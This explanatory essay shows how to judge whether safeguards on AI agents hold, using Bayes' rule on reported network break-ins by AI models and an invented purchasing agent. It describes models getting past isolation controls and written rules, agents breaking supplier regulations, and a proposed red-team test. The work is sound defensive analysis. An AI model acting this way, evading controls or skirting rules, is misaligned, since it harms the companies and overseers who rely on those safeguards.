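|---|---|---|
| A list of blocked websites | Configuration | The agent uses a site that nobody listed |
| No bank login for the agent | Removed capability | The agent finds a login or persuades someone to share one |
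| An isolated compartment on a verified core | Verified software | The agent does harm through a channel it may use |
| A director's digital signature on every payment | Cryptography | The director signs a bad payment |
| A written rule against misleading people | None of the four | The agent finds a misleading act that the rule does not clearly cover, or ignores the rule |

Someone can state exactly what each of the first four controls blocks, and a computer can check it. For example, a computer can check whether a payment has a valid signature, so a bank that rejects every unsigned payment doesn't need to predict how an AI might try to get one through.

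Nobody can specify "do not mislead people" that precisely. A true statement can mislead by leaving out the important part, and whether it misleads may depend on what the listener already believes. We therefore have neither the exact specification needed for a proof nor the list of forbidden acts needed to decide which links to remove. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this kind of rich domain, in which an AI can always look for something close to the forbidden act.

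A written rule can still be useful, because developers train models to follow such rules and a model that follows one willingly will not look for a way around it. But then the protection comes from the training, and the rule itself does nothing to stop a model that is trying to get past it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also useful but limited. Testers can find cases where it fails and developers can correct them, much as they patch software, but nobody has proved that the model will refuse in the cases they did not test.

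The label on a control can also make it look stronger than it is. Developers often say that an AI in an isolated test environment has no internet access, which sounds like a removed capability. In the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to provide that isolation. If ordinary software with undiscovered faults enforces the isolation, the control is only as strong as a configuration. It would count as a removed capability only if it used physical separation or a small, verified barrier, and if the people running the test gave the agent no other way out.

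A company can sometimes replace part of an open-ended rule with an exact one. For example, instead of telling an agent to spend sensibly, it can have the bank refuse any payment that would take the day's total above £500. This limit is cruder than the instruction. It will sometimes block a sensible purchase, and the agent could still waste £500 a day, but it could not empty the account overnight.

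## A worked judgement from result to conclusion

A company that lets an AI agent spend its money will probably combine a limit like the £500 one with several other controls. How much the Zero Energy break-ins should worry that company depends on the five checks, and the answer is different for a company that only has a network to protect. Two invented companies show the difference.

The first is an engineering firm with a well-configured network. It installs security updates promptly, gives few people administrator rights and encrypts its internal traffic, but it has no security team and nobody reads the logs. Its safeguards hold if an attacker as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, starting from one machine inside the network, fails to gain administrative control within three days.

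The second is a wholesaler whose AI agent orders supplies. The agent has a published monthly spending cap and a list of approved suppliers. A manager must sign any large order, and auditors check a random selection of orders without notice. The payment software enforces the cap and the signature, but the supplier list appears only in the agent's instructions. The safeguards count as holding if an agent trying to make a forbidden purchase succeeds in fewer than one attempt in twenty. An attempt succeeds if the purchase goes through and nobody cancels it in time.

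Both definitions assume an AI that is trying to get past the safeguards, as AISI told its models to do.

### The five checks

In the Zero Energy result, the models broke into one network with no planted path, and they did so in all 23 completed runs. This is exactly what the engineering firm fears. The wholesaler fears a forbidden purchase, which none of the models attempted, so for the wholesaler the result is only evidence that the models can work through a long and difficult problem.

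An attacker on the firm's network would start with roughly as little knowledge as the models did, and could learn by probing. The purchasing agent would start with more, since it has the cap, the supplier list and the order size that requires a signature. But it doesn't know which orders the auditors will pick or what would make the manager refuse, and finding out is risky because every order leaves a record.

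Nobody responds to an intruder at the firm, just as nobody did on Zero Energy. At the wholesaler, the manager can refuse a large order before any money moves, and an audit helps if it comes early enough to cancel the purchase. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a purchasing system that would respond more actively. If the agent's negotiations with new suppliers repeatedly came close to breaching confidentiality over several months, the system could lower the limit on the value of deals the agent may make alone.

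The firm's environment is still made up of computers, but it also has staff and probably cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. The wholesaler's environment is mixed, because its ordering software offers a short list of actions but the manager and the suppliers are people.

The firm relies on configurations and patches, the class of safeguard that failed on Zero Energy. The wholesaler's safeguards are harder to classify because two controls with the same description can work differently. In an example from *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), separate policy software suspends an order for 1.5 million, over a threshold of 1 million, until the finance director approves it. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the agent itself reasons that a $45,000 order exceeds a $10,000 threshold and refers it to a manager. Both companies could say that large orders need approval, but the second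 control depends on the agent applying the rule correctly.

*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that rejects requests exceeding a spending cap before any payment settles. In its experiments, this reduced total spending by 27.3%. That is good evidence that the cap limits ordinary overspending, but weaker evidence that it would limit an agent trying to evade it.

| Check | Engineering firm's network | Wholesaler's purchasing agent |
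|---|---|---|
| Kind of result | Close match: a completed break-in | Poor match: no model tried to make a purchase |
| Attacker's knowledge | Little at first, but probing is cheap | Knows the published rules, but probing leaves records |
| Response | None, as on Zero Energy | A manager for large orders, and audits afterwards |
| Environment | Computers, as on Zero Energy | Ordering software and people |
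| Class of safeguard | Configurations and patches, as on Zero Energy | Removed capability for the cap and signature, if the payment software works; a written rule for the supplier list |

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It uses three numbers: how strongly you held the belief beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely the evidence would be if it were false.

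Suppose the engineering firm was 60% confident, before AISI published its result, that its safeguards would hold. Out of 1,000 possible situations that fit what the firm knew then, the safeguards would hold in 600 and fail in 400.

If safeguards like the firm's hold, the Zero Energy result is surprising, because AISI took more care over its network than most companies do. Something unusual, such as the misconfigured router, would have to explain the break-ins. Suppose the result is 20% likely in that case, so it occurs in 120 of the 600 situations where safeguards hold. If they fail, the result is expected. Suppose it is then 90% likely, so it occurs in 360 of the other 400 situations.

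The firm now knows that the result occurred, which leaves 120 + 360 = 480 possible situations. The safeguards hold in 120 of these, so the firm's confidence should fall from 60% to 25%.

As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

P(hold | result) = P(result | hold) × P(hold) ÷ [P(result | hold) × P(hold) + P(result | fail) × P(fail)]

For the firm, this is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.25.

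The wholesaler also starts at 60% confidence that its safeguards hold, but it learns much less from the result. A model could be very good at breaking into Windows networks whether or not it could get a forbidden purchase past a manager, so suppose the result was 80% likely if the safeguards hold. An AI that could defeat them would probably be good at most things, including network intrusion, so suppose the result was 95% likely if they fail. The result then occurs in 480 of the 600 situations where the safeguards hold and 380 of the 400 where they fail. Its confidence falls only to 480 ÷ 860, or 56%.

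One person couldn't consistently use both sets of figures, because the firm's imply that the models had a 48% chance of breaking into Zero Energy and the wholesaler's imply 86%. Reducing the wholesaler's 80% and 95% to about 45% and 53% removes the contradiction and still gives 56%, because only the ratio between the two figures affects the answer.

If a network and a purchasing system are alike in every respect that matters, the firm's figures apply to both, and the result is 25% for both. The argument about planning AI makes this assumption when it treats all known safety controls alike.

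### Which input matters most

All these inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Changing each one by ten percentage points in either direction, up to a maximum of 100%, while keeping the others fixed shows how much it affects the final belief.

| Input changed | Firm's final belief | Wholesaler's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 56% |
| Starting belief | 18% to 34% | 46% to 66% |
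| Chance of the result if the safeguards hold | 14% to 33% | 53% to 59% |
| Chance of the result if they fail | 23% to 27% | 55% to 59% |

For the firm, the most important input is the chance of the result if its safeguards hold. People who disagree about the flaws in Zero Energy are disagreeing about this number. Someone who thinks the router and the missing Windows protections explain the break-ins might set it at 60%, which gives a final belief of 50% that the safeguards hold. If they think those flaws made little difference, they might set it at 5%, which lowers the final belief to 8%. Repeat runs without the flaws would narrow this gap.

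The wholesaler's starting belief matters most by a wide margin. The Zero Energy result lowers the wholesaler's confidence by only four points, so it would learn more from evidence about purchasing agents than from another study of network intrusion.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) already provides some of that evidence. The researchers tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each model's instructions described an environmental regulation under which large purchases should go to certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information the model had about enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

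Those rates make the models look worse than they would under a firm rule, because one version of the wording said that certification wasn't mandatory. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models complied every time. But no model complied under every condition tested, and Okamoto and colleagues concluded that putting a rule in an agent's instructions is not enough by itself. They recommend monitoring every transaction. In 96% of the violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem.

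The models in this experiment recommended a cheaper supplier even though the rule favoured another, and they were not searching for a way past a barrier. A written rule, such as the wholesaler's supplier list, can therefore fail without a skilled attacker. If the wholesaler lowers its starting belief to 40% for this reason, its final belief falls to 36%. It would have good reason to raise it again if its payment software rejected unlisted suppliers.

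### Common errors

When a test is widely reported, it is easy to count one result several times. AISI's blog post, its technical report and the articles by Zorz, Constantin and Thesis9 all describe the same runs. Repeated figures, such as 12 successes in 12 runs, are a sign of this. Someone who treated each of these five accounts as separate evidence would reduce the firm's figure from 25% to below 0.1% and the wholesaler's from 56% to 39%, without having learned anything new.

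Overlap can be harder to spot. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on 17 November, and AISI later said its results supported the rating. But Constantin reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI may already have taken those results into account. A reader would need to know whether it did before counting the two as separate evidence.

A separate source, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), reports that AI-assisted attacks have increased since September but exploit no new weaknesses. This is mildly encouraging for a firm that fixes known weaknesses promptly, but it is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra because many of these attackers use cheap open models. If such a report is 90% likely when the firm's safeguards hold and 80% likely when they fail, the firm's probability that they hold rises from 25% to 27%.

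Another error is to assume that a safeguard works because nobody has shown it to fail. One sign of this error is calling a safeguard secure without being able to name a serious attempt to defeat it. If nobody has tested the wholesaler's controls, the lack of reported failures is about equally likely whether or not they work, so it should barely change our belief that they do. The purchasing examples in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* and *Think Before You Act* illustrate how the controls should work, so they are not evidence that a determined agent would fail to get past them. The wholesaler's 56% is above half mainly because the calculation started at 60%, so it is not a finding that the safeguards probably work.

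People also quote solve rates without their conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but in Irregular's tests it averaged 59% on a set of attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench and solved none of the hardest challenges on real products. A writer could cite any of these results as the model's hacking ability. A solve rate is hard to interpret without knowing the target, where the model started, how many attempts it had and whether anyone was defending.

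The fourth error is treating an old limit of AI as a current one. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, concluded that the leading AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". By November, two models were reliable on at least one hardened network. This error usually appears as a claim about what "AI" can't do, with no model or date given. But an old finding may be only partly out of date. *AgentCyberRange* also found that AI agents fell for decoys and left warning signs under pressure from defenders. Zero Energy had no defenders, so its result can't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

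### A test that would outweigh the analogy

The wholesaler could stop relying on the analogy by testing its own purchasing system. It would need a copy with the same rules and software but invented suppliers and money. Testers would tell the strongest available model to make forbidden purchases and give it all the information the real agent has. Managers and auditors would handle the orders as usual, without knowing which ones were part of the test. The testers would record whether each purchase went through and whether anyone cancelled it in time.

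Suppose the model made 60 attempts and none succeeded. If its true success rate were one in twenty or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If the same result were 90% likely when the safeguards hold, the wholesaler's confidence that they hold would rise from 56% to 96%. Ten successes in 60 would be less than 0.1% likely if the safeguards held, and would leave the wholesaler with almost no confidence in them.

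The test would have so much influence because 60 failures are nearly 20 times as likely when the safeguards hold as when they fail. The Zero Energy result was only about 1.2 times as likely when the wholesaler's safeguards fail as when they hold.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so the testers would need to vary the orders and the managers. They should also check that the model can complete the purchase with the safeguards switched off. A second set of runs, in which the agent does its ordinary work, would show how often it tries to break a rule unprompted. The wholesaler would have to repeat the test before giving the job to a stronger model.
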